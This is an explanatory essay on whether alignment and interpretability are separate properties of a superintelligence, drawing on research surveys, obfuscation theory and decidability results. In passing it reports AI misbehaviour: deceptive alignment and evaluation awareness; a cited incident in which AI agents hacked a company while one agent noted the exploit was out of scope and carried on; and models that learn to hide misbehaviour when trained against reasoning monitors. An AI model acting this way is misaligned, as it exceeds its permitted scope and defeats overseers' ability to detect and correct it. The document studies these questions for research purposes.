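# Alignment and Interpretability as Separate Properties of a Superintelligence

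## What alignment and interpretability mean, and the four ways they combine

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is *aligned* if it reliably acts as the people it answers to intend, including in situations that its training did not cover. It is *interpretable* to a given reader if that reader, with given tools and time, can understand it well enough to explain and predict what it does; otherwise it is *opaque* to that reader. Alignment concerns the system's behavior and goals, while interpretability concerns what people can find out about the system.

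Researchers mostly study alignment and interpretability separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, observes that alignment work tries to specify the behaviour people want, while work on a model's internals supplies ways to check and control that behaviour. The survey treats how the two fit together as an open question. That question matters most for a *superintelligence*, an AI system far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, because people would rely on it for judgements they could not easily check. Nobody has built one, so the evidence on both properties comes from weaker systems.

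### Why nobody writes a neural network's rules

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which produce their outputs through long chains of arithmetic that depend on a huge number of adjustable values called weights. Training sets these weights. To train a language model, developers run a program that feeds the network text and has it predict what comes next. A formula called the loss function measures how wrong the prediction was. A procedure called backpropagation then calculates whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would have reduced the error, and the program adjusts the weight slightly in that direction. The program repeats this over enormous amounts of text. Further training then rewards the kinds of answers that people prefer.

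The training procedure is well understood. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) points out that students in a first machine-learning course often program it themselves. The finished network is harder to understand. Developers choose its architecture, learning algorithm and training data, but not the final values of its weights. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik, 2019) argues that developers therefore do not wholly determine how the network solves its task.

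The developer, or anyone else who has the network's files, can read every weight and record every *activation*, meaning the numbers the network computes while it processes an input. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) describes a network as fully transparent in this mathematical sense. But the numbers come without an explanation of what they represent. No single line of the arithmetic stands for "refuse dangerous requests", and Zednik notes that the abstract things a network learns often do not correspond neatly to individual weights.

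### Three definitions of alignment

Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, calls an AI system aligned with its operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants. If a system buys apples because it believes its operator likes them, when the operator actually prefers oranges, it is still aligned because it was trying to please the operator. More knowledge would make it a better assistant but not a more aligned one. Christiano concedes that the definition is imprecise, since it is unclear what "trying" means for a neural network. Equating a system's motive with whatever its training rewarded seems mistaken, because evolution selected humans for reproductive success, yet most people are not trying to maximise it.

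In *Six Thoughts on AI Safety*, Barak (2025) prefers to define alignment as "robust reasonable compliance" with a written specification. The system follows the specification exactly where it is clear, and elsewhere follows its spirit in a way that something like a jury of ordinary people would find reasonable. The compliance is robust if it holds even when an adversary supplies part of the input. Barak accepts that this definition rules out a machine that disobeys its chain of command for the sake of a higher morality, even if people would later be grateful.

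The philosopher Carlsmith (2025) defines what it means to solve the alignment problem. People fail if they lose control to AI systems that resist shutdown, deceive their users or seize resources, against the intentions of users and designers, until those systems are the dominant actors on the planet. People succeed if they avoid this, gain the main benefits of superintelligence, and can safely get superintelligent agents to do the work. Carlsmith does not require the agents to have perfect motives or the solution to keep working for more powerful successors.

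The same system can be aligned under one definition and not under another. A well-meaning system that keeps misreading its instructions is aligned by Christiano's definition but not by Barak's. A system that complies in every situation for some strange reason is aligned by Barak's definition, but whether it is aligned by Christiano's depends on the reason. A system whose values differ somewhat from ours could be good enough by Carlsmith's standard if it does its work properly and has no inclination to take power.

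Whether alignment is defined by motive or by conduct also affects how much interpretability matters. If it is defined by motive, evidence about the system's internals bears on it directly. If it is defined by conduct, internal evidence would be unnecessary only if somebody could observe the system in every situation it might ever meet, which is impossible. The definition at the start of this section takes the operators' intentions from Christiano and reliability in new situations from Barak. A few definitions also make transparency part of alignment, which rules out an aligned but opaque system by definition. A system is *misaligned* if it pursues something its operators do not intend, whether or not this shows in tests. A system that tries to do what its operators intend but fails through incompetence is neither aligned nor misaligned, though such incompetence is less likely in a superintelligence.

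An aligned system isn't necessarily good. Barak grants that somebody could write a specification that amounts to "do maximum harm". Harm also doesn't prove that a system is misaligned. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) gives the example of an AI system that invents the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, in the year 2000. The system did well by the intentions and knowledge of the time. If transformers later caused great damage, someone who judged only by outcomes would have to relabel it as misaligned. Großmann concludes that people have to fix the target in advance and measure the system against it.

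Alignment also comes in degrees. Barak measures reliability as engineers do, by the number of nines in the percentage, and wants more nines where the stakes are higher. A system that takes a billion actions a day and acts as intended 99.999 per cent of the time (five nines) would still go wrong ten thousand times a day.

### Four things called interpretability

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that researchers praised models as interpretable without saying what they meant, and found that they used the word for several distinct ideas. For a modern language model, four are worth distinguishing.

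*Mechanistic interpretability* explains a neural network's behaviour by finding the internal parts and steps that produce it. Barez and colleagues require the analysis to deal with the network's internals and to support claims about cause. Researchers test these claims by deleting or altering an internal part and checking whether the output changes as their explanation predicts. Such methods are called *white-box* because they inspect weights or activations, while *black-box* methods use only inputs and outputs. A mechanism has no single correct description. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) compares this to biology, where one scientist studies organs and another studies molecules, and argues that the useful level of description depends on the researcher's goal, such as controlling outputs or detecting deception.

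Reading a model's *written reasoning*, or chain of thought, is different from examining its activations. Many models produce this text while working towards an answer, and a person can read it directly. A model's *monitorability* is how well a reader can detect what it is doing from its written reasoning and its actions. The text can be very frank. Großmann cites a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One agent wrote that the exploit was "outside intended scope", added that the task was impossible and that its peers were doing it too, and carried on. Barak suspects that interpreting written reasoning may prove more robust than interpreting activations. But the written reasoning is itself an output of the network, and it may not match the computation behind the answer. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*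 (2025) lists checking whether the two match as a possible use of white-box methods.

A person may also want to understand the reasons for a decision. Zednik points out that the same event in a computer can have a physical explanation (the magnetisation of some hardware), a mathematical one (a string of binary digits) and a rational one (the string represents a goal). People often explain one another's behaviour in the rational way. Lipton remarks that humans give useful accounts of why they acted even though their brains are black boxes. Such an account can explain a single case, such as why a bank turned down a particular loan, without revealing the general pattern. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) calls understanding the single case local interpretability and understanding the general pattern global interpretability.

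The last is predicting behaviour, which researchers can measure. They show someone an explanation of a model and a new input, and ask what the model will output. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) defines simulatability as the degree to which explanations help with this prediction. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) tested five explanation methods on human users. Only two gave a clear improvement, each in just one kind of test, and users' ratings of an explanation's quality did not predict whether it helped them. Feeling that one understands a model is therefore poor evidence that one does. Correct predictions are also imperfect evidence, because a good guesser may succeed without using the explanation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* documents this problem when language models do the guessing.

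The definition of "interpretable" requires both explanation and prediction because it is possible to have one without the other. Meteorologists know the physics of the atmosphere but cannot say whether it will rain on a given day next month. A dog's owner can predict the dog very well while knowing nothing about its neurons.

### The reader, the tools and the time

Interpretability is a relation between a system and someone trying to understand it. The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a system opaque to an agent at a given time if the agent does not then know all the elements that matter for explaining it. Zednik adopts this analysis and applies it to a program that scores loan applicants. The teller who types in the data, the engineer who maintains the program, the applicant and the regulator all need to know different things, and an explanation in terms of the program's weights would be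 useless to most of them.

Interpretability depends as much on time. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019), volunteers worked through models' calculations by hand. They took noticeably longer with the neural network than with a decision tree or a simple statistical model, in some cases more than half an hour, even though the network was tiny by present standards. A model's size can matter more than its type, and Lipton argues that a small neural network may be easier to follow than a large decision tree. Tools also change what a reader can do in the time available. Inspecting a large model by eye is hopeless, but Barez and colleagues describe the sparse autoencoder, a software tool that picks out millions of recurring patterns in a model's activations without human guidance.

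Interpretability also comes in degrees. In *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, San Pedro argues that a process can be opaque to someone today and clear to the same person later, once they have learned more. Humphreys also described a stricter kind of opacity, in which the agent's own nature makes full knowledge impossible. San Pedro adds that this kind may shrink, but only to some minimum. Much of the disagreement is about where that minimum lies for humans facing a superintelligence.

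### Being aligned and being known to be aligned

Alignment is a property of the system itself, whether or not anyone has evidence of it. People could run an aligned system for years without good grounds for trusting it, or trust a misaligned one because it passed every test they set.

Passing tests is good grounds for trusting most machines. Doshi-Velez and Kim give aircraft collision avoidance as an example of a system that needs no explanation, because engineers have studied the problem well and validated the solution in real use. Unlike a collision-avoidance system, a capable AI system might behave better because it is being tested. In *deceptive alignment*, a system with other goals behaves as if aligned because it expects to be tested or corrected. This requires some degree of *evaluation awareness*, which means that a model recognises, whether or not it says so, that it is being tested.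 A model can also recognise a test without being deceptive. Because deceptive alignment is possible, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* treats good behaviour as inconclusive evidence of alignment, and Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, accepts in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that a sophisticated enough deceiver could imitate an aligned system perfectly.

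*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* argues that, in theory, the internal algorithms behind honest and deceptive behaviour should differ even where the outputs are the same. White-box methods, which inspect a network's internals, could therefore offer evidence that its outputs don't. Inspecting a network does not change its weights, though, so it can affect the system's alignment only through what people do with what they learn, such as retraining the system or declining to use it.

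The claim that alignment requires interpretability is ambiguous. It could mean that no opaque system can be aligned, that people cannot know that an opaque system is aligned, or that they cannot reliably build an aligned system without understanding it. Someone can believe that an opaque system could be aligned and still think that people could not know it was. People who seem to disagree about the claim are sometimes discussing different versions of it.

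### The four combinations

Since each property can be present or absent, there are four combinations. A car owner dealing with a mechanic could meet any of them.

| | Interpretable to the owner | Opaque to the owner |
|---|---|---|
| **Aligned** | The mechanic makes the repair the owner asked for, shows the worn part and explains the work. | The mechanic finds the fault by ear and fixes it, but cannot say how. |
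| **Misaligned** | The mechanic earns commission and pushes needless repairs, in a pattern the owner has learned to expect. | The mechanic invents faults in an engine the owner has no way to judge. |

Whether a system is interpretable depends on who is examining it. A mechanic who works by ear might be easy for another mechanic to follow. Better tools can likewise make an opaque AI system interpretable without changing the system, whereas aligning a misaligned system requires changing the system or what its operators want.

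Hardly anyone disputes that a superintelligence could be interpretable and aligned (the top-left cell), as many developers hope, or opaque and misaligned (the bottom-right cell), as people usually fear. The arguments are about the *mixed cases*, in which a system has one property without the other. Both kinds are common in ordinary life and in simple machine learning. Lipton describes a model that rated pneumonia patients as less likely to die if they also had asthma. These patients did die less often, because hospitals treated them more aggressively, but a hospital that used the model to decide who needed care first would have given them less care. The model had learned something its users did not want, and people could see what it was and why the model had learned it.

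People disagree about whether the mixed cases would remain possible in a superintelligence. They dispute whether anyone could deliberately build an aligned but opaque system, or have good reason to trust it once built. They also dispute whether people could still understand a misaligned but interpretable system when it was far more capable than they are, and whether understanding it would help them correct it.

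## Whether either property implies the other

If alignment implied interpretability, no system could be aligned but uninterpretable, and if interpretability implied alignment, no system could be interpretable but misaligned. Neither implication seems to follow from the definitions. Alignment depends on what a system does, or tries to do, across all the situations it might face, while interpretability depends on how the system is built and who is trying to understand it. Many different designs can produce the same behaviour, and some of these designs are much easier to understand than others. So knowing that a system behaves well is not enough to tell whether anyone can understand how it works.

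### A robot that knows four facts

Suppose a robot gathers supplies for its operators. When it finds an object, its sensors detect whether the object is useful, whether a human owns it, whether it is nearby and whether it is heavy. These four yes-or-no facts give 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible situations, and in each the robot either takes the object or leaves it. The operators want it to take useful objects that no human owns and leave everything else.

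A good robot follows the rule "take it if it is useful and no human owns it", and acts acceptably in all 16 situations. A bad robot follows the rule "take it if it is useful", and goes wrong whenever a human owns a useful object. That happens in four situations, since the object can be near or far and heavy or light, so the bad robot acts acceptably in the other 12. Anyone who reads English can see what each rule does and that the bad one ignores ownership.

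Now an engineer rewrites each rule as a string of 16 digits, in which 1 means "take" and 0 means "leave". To find the right digit, the robot starts from zero and adds 8 if the object is useful, 4 if a human owns it, 2 if it is nearby and 1 if it is heavy. It then multiplies the total by 5, adds 3 and divides by 16. The remainder is the digit's position in the string, counting from 0. A useful, human-owned, nearby, light object scores 8 + 4 + 2 = 14, which becomes 73 and leaves a remainder of 9. At position 9, the good robot's string has a 0 and the bad robot's has a 1, so the good robot leaves the object and the bad robot takes it. Every situation leads to a different position, so the strings reproduce the original rules exactly.

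| | One-line rule | Scrambled table |
|---|---|---|
| **Aligned** (16 of 16 acceptable) | Take it if it is useful and no human owns it. | 1000 0100 0011 0000 |
| **Misaligned** (12 of 16 acceptable) | Take it if it is useful. | 1000 1100 0111 0011 |

All four combinations exist in this small world. The two robots in each row behave identically everywhere, but someone given a minute and no knowledge of the recipe could understand only the one on the left. Being readable also doesn't keep a rule good, since the engineer can turn the good one-line rule into the bad one by deleting a few words.

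With four facts, the scrambling is weak because a reader could run the robot in all 16 situations and recover the rule from the results. With 200 yes-or-no facts, there are 2²⁰⁰ situations, or about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰, and a computer that checked a billion billion of them every second would need about 5 × 10³⁴ years. Random sampling would soon expose the bad robot, which still goes wrong a quarter of the time, but would almost certainly miss a robot that broke the good rule in a single situation. The one-line rule is as easy to check with 200 facts as with four, because a reader can see at once that no human-owned object satisfies it.

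But nobody could store a string of 10⁶⁰ digits, since Earth contains only about 10⁵⁰ atoms. A large system has to compute its decisions with something far more compact, such as a program or a neural network. Extending the toy case to large systems therefore requires compact programs that behave identically but differ in how easily people can read them.

### Scrambling programs in general

Cryptographers have studied how to make such programs. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, define an *obfuscator* as a program that makes other programs "unintelligible" while ensuring they still compute the same function. How far this is possible depends on what "unintelligible" means.

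On the strictest definition, having the obfuscated code is no more useful than being able to run it. Barak and colleagues proved that no obfuscator can achieve this for every program. They constructed functions whose source code nobody could work out just by running a program that computes them. But anyone who has the code of any efficient program for such a function, however convoluted, can quickly reconstruct the original source. These functions have no opaque implementation in the strict sense, so not every behaviour can be hidden in that sense. Barak and colleagues call their example somewhat contrived and note that weaker forms of unintelligibility may still be achievable.

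The most important of these is *indistinguishability obfuscation*, which applies to circuits, or programs laid out as a fixed arrangement of logic gates. If two circuits are the same size and give the same output on every input, no efficient method can tell which of them an obfuscated version came from, even if one is neat and the other tangled. Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, proved that such obfuscators exist for all circuits of manageable size, provided that four well-studied mathematical assumptions hold. Earlier constructions relied on assumptions that cryptographers had devised for the purpose, and others later broke several of them.

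This guarantee is relative. Barak and colleagues showed that an efficient obfuscator of this kind hides the difference between two programs about as well as any other obfuscator could. *Endogenous Interpretation* (2026) describes a related standard, best-possible obfuscation, which requires the result to reveal no more than any equivalent program does. So if a behaviour has even one unreadable implementation of a suitable size, obfuscation can produce another that reveals no more. But a very simple behaviour may not have one. A reader could ignore the good robot's code, change one fact at a time to see whether its choice changed, and soon suspect that only usefulness and ownership matter. Obfuscation can hide only what is hard to learn by running the program, which presumably includes much of what a superintelligence does.

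The argument gives less support to the interpretable half of the table. An obfuscator turns readable programs into unreadable ones, but nothing guarantees that an unreadable program has a readable equivalent. With four true-or-false facts, there are 2¹⁶, or 65,536, possible yes-or-no rules. With 200 facts, the number is 2 multiplied by itself about 10⁶⁰ times. Most of these rules have no short statement in any language, because there are far fewer short sentences than rules. If a superintelligence's abilities depended on such rules, humans might be unable to read any version of it. But the cause would be the complexity of its behaviour, which could make aligned and misaligned systems equally opaque without linking opacity to misalignment.

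A system can be opaque even when its developers don't want to obfuscate it. Barak and colleagues remark that any programmer knows "total unintelligibility is the natural state of computer programs". Ordinary training can leave neural networks in that state. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small networks that draw exactly the same picture of a skull. Each takes the coordinates of a point and outputs the colour there, so the picture shows the network's behaviour on every input. One network came from Picbreeder, an experiment that evolved images through an open-ended search. Kumar and colleagues trained the other conventionally to reproduce the evolved image.

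Kumar and colleagues could also draw the output of every internal unit as a picture, which let them see how each network built up the skull. The evolved network had largely separate and reusable parts. In the conventionally trained network, information about a single concept was split into disconnected copies, while features that should have been independent affected one another. Kumar and colleagues compare this to spaghetti code, full of copied passages and special cases. The networks are tiny, but they are a real example of two very different designs producing the same behaviour.

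Engineers sometimes also deliberately rearrange or transform a language model's internal numbers to protect users' prompts when the model runs on somebody else's servers. This is called *architectural obfuscation*. *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) measures how much such schemes interfere with standard tools for tracing a model's computation, using GPT-2-small, an early language model. A scheme that interferes with these tools makes the model harder for researchers to understand, even though its purpose is privacy.

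### Definitions that make transparency part of alignment

The independence argument treats alignment and interpretability as two properties, but some researchers count interpretability as part of alignment. *AI Alignment*, a survey by Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023), lists four characteristics that an aligned system should have: robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality. On a strict reading, an aligned but opaque system would be a contradiction. But the survey also describes the four as intermediate objectives in service of alignment. If interpretability is a means to alignment, the two are distinct, and a system could in principle become aligned by some other means.

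Their account of interpretability also combines a system's willingness to be understood with people's ability to understand it. They want its reasoning to be truthful, unconcealed and comprehensible to people. For systems that behave dishonestly in tests, they suggest either making systems honest and non-manipulative or building tools that look inside them. Honesty is a disposition of the system, whereas the tools' success depends on how complicated the system is and how much their users can grasp. A person who recognises a friend in a crowd may gladly answer every question about how they did it and still be unable to explain it. If a thief keeps a diary in plain English, whoever finds it can easily understand it, even if the thief doesn't want them to.

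*Corrigibility* also describes what a system is willing to do. Ji and colleagues define it as not resisting shutdown or changes to the system's objective. A corrigible system would let its operators alter it, but they would still have to work out what to alter. Similarly, in the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic asks its Claude models to give general priority to not undermining appropriate human oversight. A model could do this perfectly even if its overseers could not interpret its weights.

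A system's willingness to be understood does affect its interpretability, though. If the operators intend to understand their system, a system that does what they intend will explain itself as well as it can and avoid needless complication. A system that could make itself clear but chose not to would be misaligned to that extent. Alignment therefore plausibly implies that the system will try to be understood, but it may not succeed.

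Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025) take a stronger position in *Interpretability as Alignment*, arguing that internal transparency is "not optional but a basic requirement" for building aligned systems. They define alignment as behaving in line with human goals and values, and interpretability as how well humans can understand a model's internal behaviour. These definitions alone don't make interpretability a requirement for alignment, so the claim that developers need it to build aligned systems has to be supported by evidence.

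### Whether a full mechanism reveals the goal

A reader might understand every step of a system's workings and still not know what the system is trying to achieve. The reader might then have no way to establish that the system is misaligned, so it is unclear what it would mean for a system to be both interpretable and misaligned. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that seems to support this worry.

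They were studying how a machine could infer what a human wants from what the human does. They describe the human as a combination of a *reward function* and a *planner*. The reward function, *R*, scores each action in each situation. The planner, *p*, turns those scores into choices, and it includes all of the human's rationality, biases and mistakes. The resulting behaviour, called the policy, is *p*(*R*). The machine observes the policy and tries to infer the planner and the reward function from it.

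It cannot do so, because many combinations produce the same policy. For any planner *p*, define the opposite planner −*p* as the one that treats every reward function as *p* would treat its negative, so that (−*p*)(*R*) = *p*(−*R*). Then give the opposite planner the opposite reward function. The minus signs cancel:

(−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(−(−*R*)) = *p*(*R*)

An agent that wants something and pursues it competently therefore behaves exactly like an agent that wants the reverse and consistently defeats its own purpose. The good robot, for example, can be described as giving the action its operators want a score of +1 and the other action −1, then picking the action with the higher score. It can also be described as reversing the scores and picking the action with the lower one.

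| Object | Intended scores, robot picks the higher | Reversed scores, robot picks the lower | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful, no human owner | Take +1, leave −1 | Take −1, leave +1 | Takes it |
| Useful, human-owned | Take −1, leave +1 | Take +1, leave −1 | Leaves it |

Watching the robot for longer would not help, because both descriptions already match its behaviour in every situation. Preferring simpler explanations (Occam's razor) doesn't help either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a description's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces it, and two extra minus signs add almost nothing to that length. Some absurd descriptions are probably simpler than the sensible one, such as a reward function that scores everything zero paired with a planner that ignores scores and carries out the policy.

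The theorem assumes complete knowledge of the behaviour but not of the mechanism, which provides further information. Somebody who opened the robot might find a stored list of scores and a component that picks the highest or the lowest. They could then predict the effect of replacing that component, which behaviour alone does not reveal. A replacement that picks the highest score would keep the robot good if the stored scores were the intended ones, but would reverse every decision if the scores were reversed.

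Even so, several explanations may fit one mechanism. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained very small networks on simple logical tasks so that they could list and test every candidate explanation. One network, with two hidden layers of three units each, learned to answer yes when exactly one of its two inputs was yes. They proposed two different algorithms for this task and tested each by altering the network's internal values. Both algorithms predicted the results perfectly, and each matched the network in several places. Many different parts of the network could also perform the whole task alone, and each of those parts had several valid interpretations. Méloux and colleagues suggest that one response is to stop expecting a unique explanation and ask only that explanations help people predict or control the system.

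Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions*, meaning beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Humans often agree about one another's motives, so they must share some of these assumptions. Someone reading an AI system's internals would need them too, for example the assumption that a system which reliably brings about some result is aiming at it. How much this matters depends on the definition of alignment. If alignment depends on motive, as in Christiano's definition, a reader with a complete account of the mechanism must still judge what the system's motives are. If it depends only on conduct, the ambiguity does no harm, because the rival descriptions all imply the same actions, including that the bad robot takes people's belongings.

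### What Rice's theorem rules out

Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Rice published in 1953, states that no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all behaviours have that property or none does. This can give the impression that nobody could verify that a system is aligned, even with its complete code.

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) applies this to AI and gives an informal version of the proof. Suppose a verifier could examine any system's code and correctly label the system aligned or misaligned. An adversary could then write a system that runs the verifier on the system's own code, then behaves unacceptably if the label is "aligned" and well if the label is "misaligned". The verifier is wrong either way, so a verifier that works for every system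 can't exist.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, stresses that the theorem concerns only what a program computes, not how its code is written. Properties of the code itself, such as having no more than 100 internal states, are decidable. The theorem therefore fits the independence argument, since it shows that no general procedure can determine how a system behaves from how it is built.

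People can still prove things about particular systems, as the one-line rule for the good robot shows. Melo and colleagues point out that developers could build an unlimited number of systems proved acceptable by starting with components they have proved acceptable and combining them only in ways that preserve that property.

Developers can also restrict themselves to systems that always finish. An ordinary neural network performs a fixed amount of arithmetic on each input, so if the input is *L* bits long, somebody could in principle test all 2<sup>*L*</sup> possibilities. For 200 bits, there are again too many to test, so this method works in theory but not in practice. Großmann reports recent results consistent with this. For feed-forward networks, in which data pass straight from input to output, checking alignment over all inputs is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that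 is fast in every case. For designs that can carry out any computation, it is undecidable. Großmann notes that these are worst-case results, so particular kinds of system may be easier to check.

Developers may be able to prove that a system is aligned without analysing its network. Melo and colleagues describe a filter in which a separate program, the judge, examines each output and replaces any unacceptable one with a safe default. Every output of the combined system then passes the judge's test, even if nobody understands the network. Such a system would be opaque but provably aligned, at least by the judge's standard. The hard part is writing a judge that captures what people want, and frequent defaults could make the system less useful. The guarantee can also fail if the network runs in an open-ended loop, as it does in AI agents, unless the design forces the loop to stop. Melo and colleagues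 add that the same technique could produce a provably misaligned system.

A superintelligence might also rewrite itself. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a single fixed, finite system can be checked in principle, but proves that no algorithm can determine in general whether a safe system will remain safe after its next modification. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety. That seems too strong as a claim about every individual system, because developers could permit only changes that come with a proof of safety. Gumbau Mezquita regards such restrictions as sacrifices of generality, speed or exactness. They may well be, but the theorem doesn't make them impossible.

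### Independence in logic and correlation in practice

Alignment and interpretability are logically independent if a superintelligence could, without contradiction, have both, either one alone, or neither. This doesn't determine how common each combination would be. Being tall does not imply being heavy, but tall people are heavier on average, and alignment and interpretability might be correlated in the same way.

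One reason to expect a positive correlation between interpretability and alignment is that developers can more easily find and remove faults in a system they understand. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues that people cannot meaningfully predict misaligned behaviour, and struggle to rule it out, because they do not understand the internal mechanisms of AI models. If so, more misalignment will probably remain in opaque systems than in interpretable ones, although this does not show that any particular opaque system is misaligned.

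Tangled internals might also cause both opacity and misalignment. Kumar and colleagues suspect that fractured networks generalise poorly where training data are sparse, because they apply a principle in some contexts but not in others. Such a network could therefore be unreliable in new situations as well as hard to read. The skull networks cannot test this idea directly, since each picture already shows the network's behaviour on every input. But when Kumar and colleagues varied the weights, the networks with cleaner internals were much better at producing meaningful variations of the image, which hints that the idea may be right. That the same is true of large language models is still a hypothesis.

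Some pressures could instead make alignment and interpretability diverge. Sengupta and colleagues acknowledge that the design constraints they recommend for interpretability reduce a model's raw capacity. Developers who compete on capability may therefore accept more opacity, whether or not their systems are aligned. A misaligned system that expected people to correct it would also have a reason to stay hard to interpret. Attempts to improve alignment can also make a model less interpretable. Großmann cites evidence that monitoring a model's written reasoning helps detect hidden misbehaviour, but that training the model against the monitor can encourage concealment. The model may then look better in tests while people learn less from its reasoning. A correlation in today's models could therefore weaken or reverse in a superintelligence that developers trained differently.

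## What an aligned but opaque superintelligence would be like

Suppose a country's health ministry has taken advice from a superintelligence for ten years. The ministry wants to reduce early deaths without coercing or deceiving anyone, and the system is trying to achieve exactly that. Deaths have fallen every year and none of the advice has turned out badly, but nobody can explain how the system does it. The example stipulates that the system is aligned, but the ministry's only evidence of this is the system's record.

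### Mechanism, plans and concepts

The ministry might not understand the system's mechanism, its plans or its concepts. If only the mechanism is opaque, the ministry can still understand the advice. For example, the system might recommend vaccinating dock workers before the winter and give reasons that any epidemiologist can check. Nobody knows how the network came up with the idea, but the ministry can judge it on its merits.

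If the plans are opaque too, the ministry understands each instruction but not how the instructions together produce the result. The system asks it to move some bus stops, change the opening hours of 40 libraries and buy a different grade of road salt, and predicts that this will prevent an epidemic. Durán and Formanek (2018) point out in *Grounds for Trust* that people can fail to know the steps of a computation either because they have no access to them or because they don't have time to check them all. An honest system could give the ministry access by printing its whole argument, but if the argument had a billion steps, someone who read one every second without stopping would need almost 32 years.

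If the concepts are opaque, people can't understand even a short explanation. Suppose the system reports that its plan keeps a certain quantity low, but the quantity corresponds to nothing in human medicine or statistics, and every attempt to put it into words leaves out whatever makes the plan work. Perhaps people could learn such a concept with enough teaching. Until they do, they can judge the plan only by its effects on things they already know how to measure, and it may have effects they would never think to look for.

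### Humans aligned with ants

Nobody can give an example of an option that humans could not have thought of. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer avoids this problem by reversing the roles and imagining that ants had somehow aligned humans with their own interests. Conitzer assumes that the alignment works and asks whether the ants would be happy with it, using a series of imaginary memoirs. "Aligned" here means that the humans do what the ants would want according to the ants' own concepts, which may differ from looking after ants as humans understand it.

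In one memoir, the humans build bridges for their colony and spear anteaters but never study disease, so they don't know what to do when the colonies start to collapse. In another, the humans get their satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they farm anteaters across much of the land and release them next to the colonies to kill them. Sometimes an anteater eats many ants before the humans kill it. The ants could not have foreseen this, and nobody could explain it to them afterwards, because they cannot grasp what an anteater farm is.

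Rules that might prevent such farms also prevent a lot of help. If humans may only give the ants information, they can tell them where food and predators are but cannot explain infection. If humans may act only in ways that ants recognise, they can steer an infected ant away from the colony but may not use an antifungal, so many colonies die. An opaque system that really is aligned is attractive because it could give us help we don't understand, as an antifungal would help the ants.

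The ants would have trouble recognising success. In the farming case, an ant sees an anteater appear and humans kill it, and it would see the same thing if the humans were honestly protecting it. When a fungus strikes, ants cannot distinguish humans who do not care from humans who lack permission to act. They learn even less when things go well. In a later memoir, humans have spread to other planets to protect the ants from new diseases, meteorites and eventually the ageing sun, while the ants live as they always did, unaware that planets exist. Those ants would have the same evidence if nobody were protecting them and they had been lucky.

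The last memoir concerns a choice about which the ants have no wishes. A Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences decides that ants would probably like some of their number to travel at close to the speed of light, so that they could watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts that it makes sense to ask what the ants would want, since ants that could understand the question would be different creatures. It is clear what alignment would mean for a system with an opaque mechanism, but if the system's concepts are opaque, there might be no fact about whether its operators intended the result, even if it did its best. Someone who believes in objective moral truths may be more comfortable leaving such choices to the system, though Conitzer warns that the right thing to do might be to let humanity go extinct.

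The health ministry is better off than the ants because it can count deaths, carry out surveys and tell the system in general terms to avoid anything irreversible. It seems implausible to Conitzer that AI will end up only somewhat ahead of the best humans. Conitzer finds it more plausible that language and culture might let humans keep up with AI's reasoning, but not something to be confident about.

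People could therefore recognise success only where it affects something they already measure, and would have to take the rest on trust. People trust doctors and companies without direct access to anyone's thoughts, often because of their past performance, so the obvious evidence to consider first is the system's track record.

### What a perfect record shows

Statisticians use a shortcut called the *rule of three*. If a system passes *n* independent tests and fails none, its true failure rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95 per cent confidence. To see why, suppose the system fails each test with probability *p*. It then passes all *n* tests with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this 5 per cent:

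(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. If the true rate were any higher, a run with no failures would happen less than one time in twenty.

For a million tests, the bound is three failures in a million. But a system taking a billion actions a day could stay within that bound and still fail 3,000 times a day. To lower the bound to one failure a day, testers would need three billion tests without a failure. Major decisions are too rare to provide many tests. If the ministry has followed ten major recommendations and all of them worked, the exact version of the calculation shows only that the failure rate is probably below 26 per cent.

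A regulator might want a more general method. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes certifying AI systems with Hoeffding's inequality, a formula for how far an observed average is likely to be from the true one. The formula gives very cautious limits. After a million tests without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate at the same confidence is about 1.2 in a thousand, 400 times the rule-of-three figure. *Bounding the Black Box* accepts that developers might have to retrain or abandon systems that are in fact safe enough, and that there would always be some chance that the true rate is higher than the certified one.

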